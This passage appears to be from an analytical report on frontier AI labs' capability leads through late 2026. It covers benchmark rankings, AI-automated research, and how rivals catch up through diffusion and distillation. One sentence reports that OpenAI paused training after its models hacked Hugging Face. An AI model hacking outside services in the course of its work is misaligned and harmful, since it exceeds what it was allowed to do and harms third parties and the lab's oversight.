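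DeepSeek's models show how that was possible. V3, an ordinary language model released in late December, scored 133.1. R1, which added reasoning training to V3's base model, came out 25 days later and scored 6.6 points higher. OpenAI's advantage was largely a new training method, and other labs already had models good enough to benefit from it. The first company to release a product using such a discovery gains several points at once, and the others gain about as much when they adopt it, without repeating years of work.

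Release-day gaps also don't account for models that rivals have almost ready. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place from OpenAI. Buntz (2025) recounts in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly declared an internal "code red", and the company hurried out a model codenamed Garlic. It launched 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, as GPT-5.2. No lab could have built a frontier model from scratch in that time, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before Google took the lead.

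The o1 case also shows that the gap test can mislead when the pace of progress changes. The test uses the pace before a model's release, which for o1 was 6 points a year. At that pace, o1 was 15 months ahead and met the strict gap threshold. At the faster pace that followed, it was 6.4 months ahead and barely met the loose threshold. Rivals overtook OpenAI in 14 weeks, and few people would call such a short lead "well beyond the frontier". Tenure is therefore the more informative measure when a new method has just changed the pace of progress.

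o3, by contrast, held a small lead for a long time. On its release in April 2025, it was only 2.4 points ahead of the best rival, yet no competitor passed it for seven months. Between late March and mid-November 2025, the best score from any company other than OpenAI rose by just 2.3 points, from 144.6 to 146.9. Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 in July. Gemini 3 Pro then raised the best rival score by 6 points.

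### Two models that looked further ahead

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, so it does not count as a product lead. It is still relevant because several outside tests suggested it was unusually capable. METR put its 50% time horizon at no less than 16 hours, but this lower bound does not show how far ahead the model was.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested frontier models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that result by May, so any lead on this test lasted only weeks. But with only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two models could still differ a lot.

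Mythos Preview also seems to have had an effect outside the tests. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used it to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. Other models may have contributed to the increase, as GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April.

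Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about language models, argued that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the ECI. The public index's July data has no score for Mythos Preview, but a related model's score gives a rough idea of where it would fall. Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line for that date.

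If Mythos Preview had been just as good in early April, it would have stood about 3 points above the trend and 4 points above GPT-5.4 Pro, then the best model ordinary customers could buy. That is a lead of a little over three months. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April would have cut the lead to less than a point. Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score, and Mythos 5 was probably the stronger model, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Marcus is probably right about general capability, though a model can be near the trend overall and still be far ahead in a field such as computer security.

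OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which paying customers could use, led most leaderboards when it came out in September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave Astra 62.7% using its standard setup. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in July.

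OpenAI advertised a score of 98.6%. Engadget repeated VentureBeat's warning that models take this test in different configurations, some with persistent memory and some without. Astra's two scores differ by 36 percentage points, more than the 33 points between Astra and Opus 5 on ARC Prize's figures. A result that depends this much on the surrounding software is weak evidence of the size of a lead.

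A benchmark can also turn a modest difference in capability into a large difference in score. On Epoch's logistic curve, going from 30% to 63% takes 1.36/s points of capability, where s is the steepness of the benchmark. If s is 0.25, that is 5.4 points, about the gap between Astra and Opus 5 on the ECI. Astra led its best rival on that index by only 2 points. Astra shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed both within weeks.

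### The standing in late 2026

Anthropic has done better on the Artificial Analysis index than on Epoch's ECI. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5, the best model from another company, by about five points on the Artificial Analysis index. By late July, Anthropic's lead had shrunk to two points. Opus 5 scored 61, Fable 5 scored 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on the ECI at that time.

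t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models led or shared the lead on the Artificial Analysis index until late October, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon displaced Opus 5.5. Most customers could not use Carbon until its general release, which TecAdmin (2026) dates to 10 November, after a preview for people defending computer systems. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored five points higher than Carbon, the day before. Carbon's two weeks in first place therefore don't count as a lead if only generally available models are compared.

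That five-point lead lasted eight days, until OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reduced it to three points on 17 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day and reported its score as 61. Fable 5.2 remained first after these releases, but only at its highest effort setting.

Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, produced a different ranking. IT之家 (2026) published Arena's rankings for 9 to 15 November, just before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

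| Ranking | Leader | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, after 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 |
| Arena, overall | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1526 | Meta's Muse Wonder, 1511 |
| Arena, web page design and coding | Claude Fable 5.2, 1838 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1768 |
| Arena, agents | Claude Fable 5.2, 30.5% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 16.9% |

The overall and web development rankings use Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into an expected share of wins. Carbon's 15-point lead over Muse Wonder means voters should prefer its answer about 52% of the time. Fable 5.2's 70-point lead in web development corresponds to about 60%. Fable 5.2 was not yet in the overall ranking because Arena lists a new model only after it has received enough votes.

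The agent ranking uses a separate percentage score for how much a model improves results on multistep tasks. Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Carbon, with a margin of error of about 3 points. A similar gap across software, science and office work would be a serious candidate for a breakaway, but this result reflects users' judgements from the model's first week.

OpenAI's own figures suggest the opposite for similar work. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. It also claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59.3% at its September launch. If the scores are comparable, Fable 5.2 got about 59%, no better than OpenAI's model from two months earlier.

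Records on individual tests were passing from one lab to another within days. Hindustan Times reported that, in Anthropic's launch figures, the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% and GPT-6 Astra 68.1% on a benchmark of scientific work in a command-line terminal. Eight days later, OpenAI claimed the record for GPT-6.2 Astra, saying it scored 9 points higher than its predecessor, which would put it at about 77%.

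Fable 5.2's lead can be converted into months only roughly. In June, Fable 5 was about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index and 3.8 points ahead on the ECI, which is equal to just over three months of progress. If an index point represented about as much progress in November, Fable 5.2 started with a three-month lead over Carbon and had a two-month lead after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The index changed versions between June and November, so the true leads could be quite different, but they would have to be several times larger to reach a year.

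Customers may notice the difference mainly on their hardest work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi thinks Fable 5.2 stands out on difficult, complex or very long tasks. For most other purposes, he finds it not noticeably better than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells at half the price.

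## Whether AI-run research turns a small lead into a large one

Claude Fable 5.2's lead of two or three months in November 2026 would have to grow several times over to reach a year. AI-run research could do that only if it sped up progress, and did so more at one lab than at its rivals. Researchers have studied the speedup in some detail but have hardly looked at how it would differ between labs.

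### How the feedback works

Staff at a lab with a fixed stock of chips can use its current model to write training code, run experiments and try out ideas. An idea that works raises the lab's algorithmic efficiency, the capability it gets from a given amount of training compute. The lab then trains a better model on the same chips and uses it for the next round of research, so the next improvement comes sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

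Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, and researchers at Epoch AI, weigh the two effects with a single number, r. This is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling efficiency doubles the research the lab gets through in a month. Each new doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the lab now works twice as fast. So:

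time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates without new chips or staff, but if r is below 1, it slows unless the lab keeps adding them. With r at 2, the doublings shorten so fast that the formula gives infinitely many of them within 41 months, though some physical limit would intervene long before that.

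No lab has handed all its research over to AI yet, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They multiply r by the extra research effort that a lab gets from a more capable model and by the extra capability that it gets from better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product, the strength of the loop, is greater than 1.

They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so to meet the condition, each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

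The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported producing four times as much with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

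Their conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when it includes every stage of training, which would put r at about 2.1. On the other side, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety organisation, offers a low-confidence guess that AI helps Anthropic about as much as if its staff worked 1.55 times faster. Putting these figures into the formula gives very different strengths for the loop:

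| Speed-up from AI | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 1.55 times | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1. But the calculation averages over 16 points of progress, so it understates the current strength if the latest models added most of the benefit. In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors said that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

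Faster progress on the ECI can't settle whether AI-run research is widening a lab's lead, because a lab can also speed up by buying more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, improvements compound, and this can begin before anyone notices faster progress.

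### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest into experiments. If a lab had ten times as many capable researchers but no more chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

Redwood Research gives a rough formula for this limit:

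speed of algorithmic progress = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If staff work four times faster with the same compute, algorithms improve about 2.15 times faster. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress is about 1.75 times faster. Staff would have to work about 5.3 times faster to double the pace of overall progress. The exponents used in this estimate are guesses. With the same fourfold speed-up, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times faster if labour's exponent were 0.3, and about 2.1 times faster if it were 0.7.

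Even this may be too generous for very large speed-ups. The formula lets labour partly substitute for compute, but more thinking can't replace some experiments. Two economists tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

AI-run research faces limits besides chips. Some algorithms become useful only in larger training runs, and others have little room left to improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AI also helps most with work that a computer can check quickly, so Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts and stall when the remaining work is harder to automate.

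They also distinguish faster progress in narrow skills, such as optimising code, from faster progress in the broad skills that customers pay for. A lab could pull far ahead in programming and mathematics this way, but it would fail the breadth test if its model stayed ordinary at office work.

### Two labs on the same path

According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, America's major frontier labs are already automating large parts of their research and engineering.

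Suppose two labs are three months apart on the same path, and the pace of progress, now 14 ECI points a year, doubles every year. The table also uses Epoch AI's rough rule that a five-point gain doubles the length of task a model can handle.

| | Pace, points a year | Leader's gap in points | Length of tasks, leader against follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 3.2 | 1.6 times |
| After one year | 28 | 6.4 | 2.4 times |
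| After two years | 56 | 12.9 | 6 times |
| After three years | 112 | 25.7 | 35 times |

Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill could lead to large gaps in power in this way. Yet the leader would fail the tenure test, because the follower would still be only three months behind. It would also fail the gap test, because 25.7 points is just under four months of progress at the previous year's average pace.

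The follower's delay may even be shorter than three months. If both labs keep buying chips, the follower reaches each stage with more chips than the leader had at that stage, so it gets through the stage faster and the delay shrinks.

Feedback does magnify a lasting advantage, such as more chips or better use of AI. If a lab always had twice its rival's staff and research compute, and none of its discoveries leaked, Cunningham and colleagues' formula with r at 1 implies that its lead would eventually settle at about 4.5 ECI points without feedback. The lead would be 5.5 points with a loop strength of 0.18, and about 10 with a loop strength of 0.56. Ten points is almost nine months at the current pace, enough to meet the loose threshold but not the strict one.

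A lab that sells its model weakens its own advantage, because rivals can use the model too. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) raises the possibility that most people at Google DeepMind were using Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power. It also suggests that the models Anthropic sells to the public might help engineers more than the internal models of its closest rival, OpenAI.

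### What the labs report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its own research is done by AI. In September 2026 it introduced an index based on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

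Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, which it sorted into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's own product graded the work. Overstating AI's contribution at that step would inflate the result.

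The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If it were a share of staff time, and Claude reduced that time to zero without affecting the rest, research would go only 1.35 times faster. In practice people still spend time supervising Claude, though it also speeds up work that it does not lead. The work that people still do limits the overall speed. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

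Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

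Staff may be poor judges of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a critique of an earlier Anthropic risk report, says it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research also points out that people with AI tools take on work they would never have done by hand. They may be right that their work would take four times as long without AI, even though much of it was not worth that effort. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI automates all of it, so its review gives no simple reason to expect slow progress.

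Anthropic has stronger evidence on tasks with a clear score. It asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

AI models achieved less in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further one percent gain took roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models the optimised code and up to $10,000 each for computing, but they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. Frontier labs have been tuning their training code for years, so their daily work probably resembles the speedrun more than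 Anthropic's test.

Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate and harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. The test shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

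In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

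OpenAI makes a broader claim with less detail. In September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks OpenAI's own chart shows flat performance on real research tasks. OpenAI does use far more AI in its research than before. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. But that figure measures use, and a company may use a tool much more well before its results improve as much.

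The same September post reported that OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). If a lab's research agents cause an accident, the lab can lose some of the time it gained by using them.

Estimates of the effect on overall AI progress are much lower than the headline figures. At the start of April 2026, Redwood Research guessed that AI was making engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times faster, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. In its September system card, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

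The website Globaia gives a higher, more recent figure. It reports that METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. Globaia puts the pace of progress at about twice normal and links it to well-specified tasks. This account is second-hand, and other work may have sped up less than well-specified tasks. If the pace of AI progress as a whole had doubled, Redwood Research's formula would imply that AI's help was now equivalent to speeding up labour more than fivefold, a very large rise since April.

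### When AI might do all the research

A 12-month tenure must begin by the end of 2030, so full automation in 2031 would come too late to help any lab qualify.

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes this to include full or nearly full automation of AI research, and gives it about a 6% chance. Working backwards from Anthropic's forecast, it estimates that AI should make research engineers about five times faster by September 2026 and automate their work almost completely by December. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas Anthropic measured in August, so the forecast can now come true only with a very abrupt change.

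Other forecasts put it later. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. After the release of Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's analysis forecast that AI would match human researchers in about five years, around 2031. The forecast would have been about two and a half years if the analysis had accepted Anthropic's fourfold figure. Much of the disagreement about dates is therefore about how useful the models already are.

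In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 8%. Such an acceleration would be much larger than any lab has demonstrated.

### How different the labs would have to be

A lab that starts two months ahead needs to gain another ten months to lead by a year. The table shows how much faster than its nearest rival it must advance to do that, if the difference in pace lasts for one, two or four years. A lead here means the time the rival would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's current level. The last column uses Redwood Research's formula to convert the required pace into a labour speed-up for the leader, assuming that the rival's speed-up is 1.55 and that both labs have the same growth in compute.

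| Duration of the difference | Leader's pace relative to the rival's | Leader's labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.83 times | 6.3 |
| Two years | 1.42 times | 3.6 |
| Four years | 1.21 times | 2.5 |

A modest difference would therefore be enough if it lasted four years. But the leader would have to keep its discoveries to itself throughout, and the rival's speed-up from AI would have to stay at 1.55 while the leader's grew. If the rival's grew too, the leader would need a correspondingly larger speed-up.

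Nobody appears to have measured such a difference. Anthropic's index covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI has published no matching figure for its "research intern". The closest comparison is Redwood Research's guess in April that AI was speeding up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. Even if AI had not sped up Google's progress at all and had made Anthropic's overall progress the full 1.2 times as fast, the gap between them would only just match the four-year figure in the table. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was presumably much smaller.

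Rankings from early 2026 offer a rough check on whether a better research tool quickly produces a better product. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered by then, with an especially strong lead in coding agents, the tool most responsible for speeding up AI research. Anthropic should therefore have been gaining on OpenAI if the effect were quick, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April almost 6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best model on general sale. Fable 5 then put Anthropic slightly in front in June.

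That recovery might reflect faster research, but there are simpler explanations. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview may have seemed ahead of the trend in coding by chance, because Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the ECI, or because Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. If better research tools were behind the recovery, Anthropic should have kept gaining with each release, but in September GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI back in front by 2 points.

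## Whether rivals can copy or outspend a leader

Even a lab that stays faster than its rivals may not pull away, because they learn from it. The further behind they are, the more they can learn. They can also buy more chips.

### A model of catching up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a small mathematical model to ask how long the United States and China could sustain an agreement to pause AI development. The same equations can describe two labs. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which is fastest when the gap G is widest:

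follower's speed = a + δG

Here δ is the rate at which diffusion closes the gap. If the leader stops, the follower gains quickly at first, then more slowly as less remains to copy, until it has only its own research to rely on.

Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research, δG/a, at the moment the leader stops. The follower then draws level after ln(1 + u)/δ. If it had been keeping pace until then, it trailed by G/(a + δG), which Gan calls the raw lead. Dividing one by the other gives:

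catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that does all its own research has a u of zero and closes a six-month lead in six months. When u is about 3.9, the ratio is 2, and the same lead takes 12 months to close.

At the current pace, a six-month lead is 7 ECI points. With u at 3.9, the follower gains about 11 of its 14 points a year from diffusion and 3 from its own research while the leader is still improving. If the leader stops improving, the gap shrinks to 4.1 points after three months, 2.2 after six and 0.9 after nine. Closing the last point takes more than three months.

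Gan estimated how much followers depend on diffusion by working backwards from the 12-month catch-up time, not by measuring it directly. That catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. With the same catch-up time, a raw lead of four months instead of six would imply that 94% of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and a lead of eight months would imply 58%.

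A leader that keeps moving matters more for this forecast. Gan shows that the gap then settles where the leader's extra speed balances diffusion:

settled gap = (leader's speed − a) / δ

Gan does not work in ECI points, so the values below are illustrative assumptions. Suppose the leader advances 14 points a year, the follower's own research adds 10, and δ is 0.8 a year. The gap settles at 5 points. If only the leader's speed doubles, the gap settles at 22.5 points.

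Dividing the settled gap by the leader's speed gives the time the follower needs to match each new model.

| Case | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | δ | Settled gap, points | Delay, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 14 | 10 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Both labs double their speed | 28 | 20 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 28 | 10 | 0.8 | 22.5 | 9.6 |
| Follower's own speed halves | 14 | 5 | 0.8 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
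| Diffusion halves | 14 | 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Leader doubles its speed and diffusion halves | 28 | 10 | 0.4 | 45 | 19.3 |

A large lead therefore requires a faster leader, a slower follower or less diffusion. Any one of these changes, by a factor of two, is enough to push the lead past the six-month threshold, but only the combination in the last row pushes it past the 12-month threshold.

Speed alone also cannot give the leader a delay of more than 1/δ years, which is 15 months when δ is 0.8. To keep a delay of 12 months, the leader would have to move five times as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's main scenario, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, or about 1.28 a year as a rate. The maximum delay is then a little over nine months, so no lab could hold a one-year lead by speed alone.

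That ceiling depends on diffusion continuing to grow in proportion to the gap. A follower 45 points behind might lack the chips or skill to use what it learns, and the gap would then exceed the ceiling.

Gan's model also fits the top three labs poorly. In it, a follower whose own research is slower than the leader's never overtakes a leader that keeps advancing, but these three labs have repeatedly replaced one another in first place on the ECI. Their research speeds must be close, so their order at any moment depends largely on which lab released a model most recently. The model's fixed leader and follower better describe the American labs and the Chinese labs.

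### How capability reaches rivals

American labs probably learn from each other mostly through publications and staff moves, for the reasons Abiri gave. How much they learn this way is hard to measure, because nobody records which ideas engineers take with them to a new job.

Public rankings also help, because every developer can use them to see what is achievable and where it is behind. Leading countries can also learn from followers. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, as Epoch AI notes, so American labs can study them in full. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

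Suppliers can also spread an advantage to rivals. Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for a decade, but Lee (2025), in *Google and Anthropic approach LLMs differently*, points out that both Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were trained with TPUs. This weakens any lasting edge in training that the chips might have given Google. Anthropic signed a deal in October 2025 to use up to one million TPUs, some in its own buildings. Google could still keep its newest chips for itself, but it would lose a very large customer.

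#### Distillation

The best-documented way for rivals to copy a leader is distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) it accused three Chinese developers of getting access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which 13 million came from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek.

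According to Anthropic, besides collecting answers, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished response, which produces material for training a reasoning model. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, so that the grades could be used to train another model. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

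Later complaints involved much larger numbers. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the September figure of more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba from May to July, peaking at almost 3 million a day. The periods overlap, so the counts can't be added.

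American agencies support the complaint. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. According to Just Security, OpenAI had already told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China's government called the accusations unfounded and said distillation is common across the industry. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials told their American counterparts at a meeting in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where copying amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

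None of the three companies accused in February had replied by the time TechInformed reported the story. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in its later Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called Anthropic's complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder" in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

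It is unclear how much capability the copying transferred. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, but its figures measure traffic, not the effect on the resulting models. Some of the traffic may not have been for training. Exame reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of quietly passing some of their customers' questions to Claude and showing the customers its answers. Anthropic also has a stake in the dispute, because it supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

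Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and its report in The Straits Times suggests that distillation has spread from research into ordinary industrial use in China. Distillation can transfer selected skills from a leading model to smaller systems that are cheaper to run, but it cannot reproduce the model's full range of skills or remove the need for advanced chips.

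Copying is also hard to stop. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which blocking fraudulent accounts doesn't prevent.

However, only copying by the nearest rival reduces a leader's lead over all other developers. In November 2026 Anthropic's nearest rival was OpenAI or Google, but all the complaints about distillation are about Chinese companies. Ending distillation in China completely would not change Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

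#### Cheaper repetition

A follower usually needs less computation to reach a known result than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, for some of the models on its index. In its data from May 2026, several Chinese models match or nearly match American ones that took far more:

| American model | Chinese model | Months later | ECI scores | Compute, American model relative to Chinese |
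|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 126.0 and 133.1 | 6 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May update | 3 | 142.0 and 142.2 | 8 times |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 150.0 and 148.2 | 11 times |

Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the last ratio could be well off. The comparison also makes the followers look more efficient than they are, because training compute leaves out failed experiments and whatever the leader spent on a model whose outputs the follower used.

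Chinese developers' models improved quickly with little extra training compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 15 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, released 13 months earlier, and used about 1.8 times the compute. That is roughly the pace of the frontier, although several of those points were a one-off gain from adding reasoning training.

How long a shortage of compute holds a rival back depends partly on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues use two estimates of that rate. At the lower estimate, efficiency triples each year, so a rival with a third of the leader's training compute can repeat a result after a year if the methods become common knowledge. At the higher estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year, and the same rival needs less than six months. Buying more chips in the meantime shortens both delays.

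### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured the time since the last date on which no released model was clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it outscores the older leader in at least 5% of repeated statistical fits. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average delay rose to six months.

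The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the stricter figure looks closer to what most people would mean by a lag. The true lag may be even longer, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

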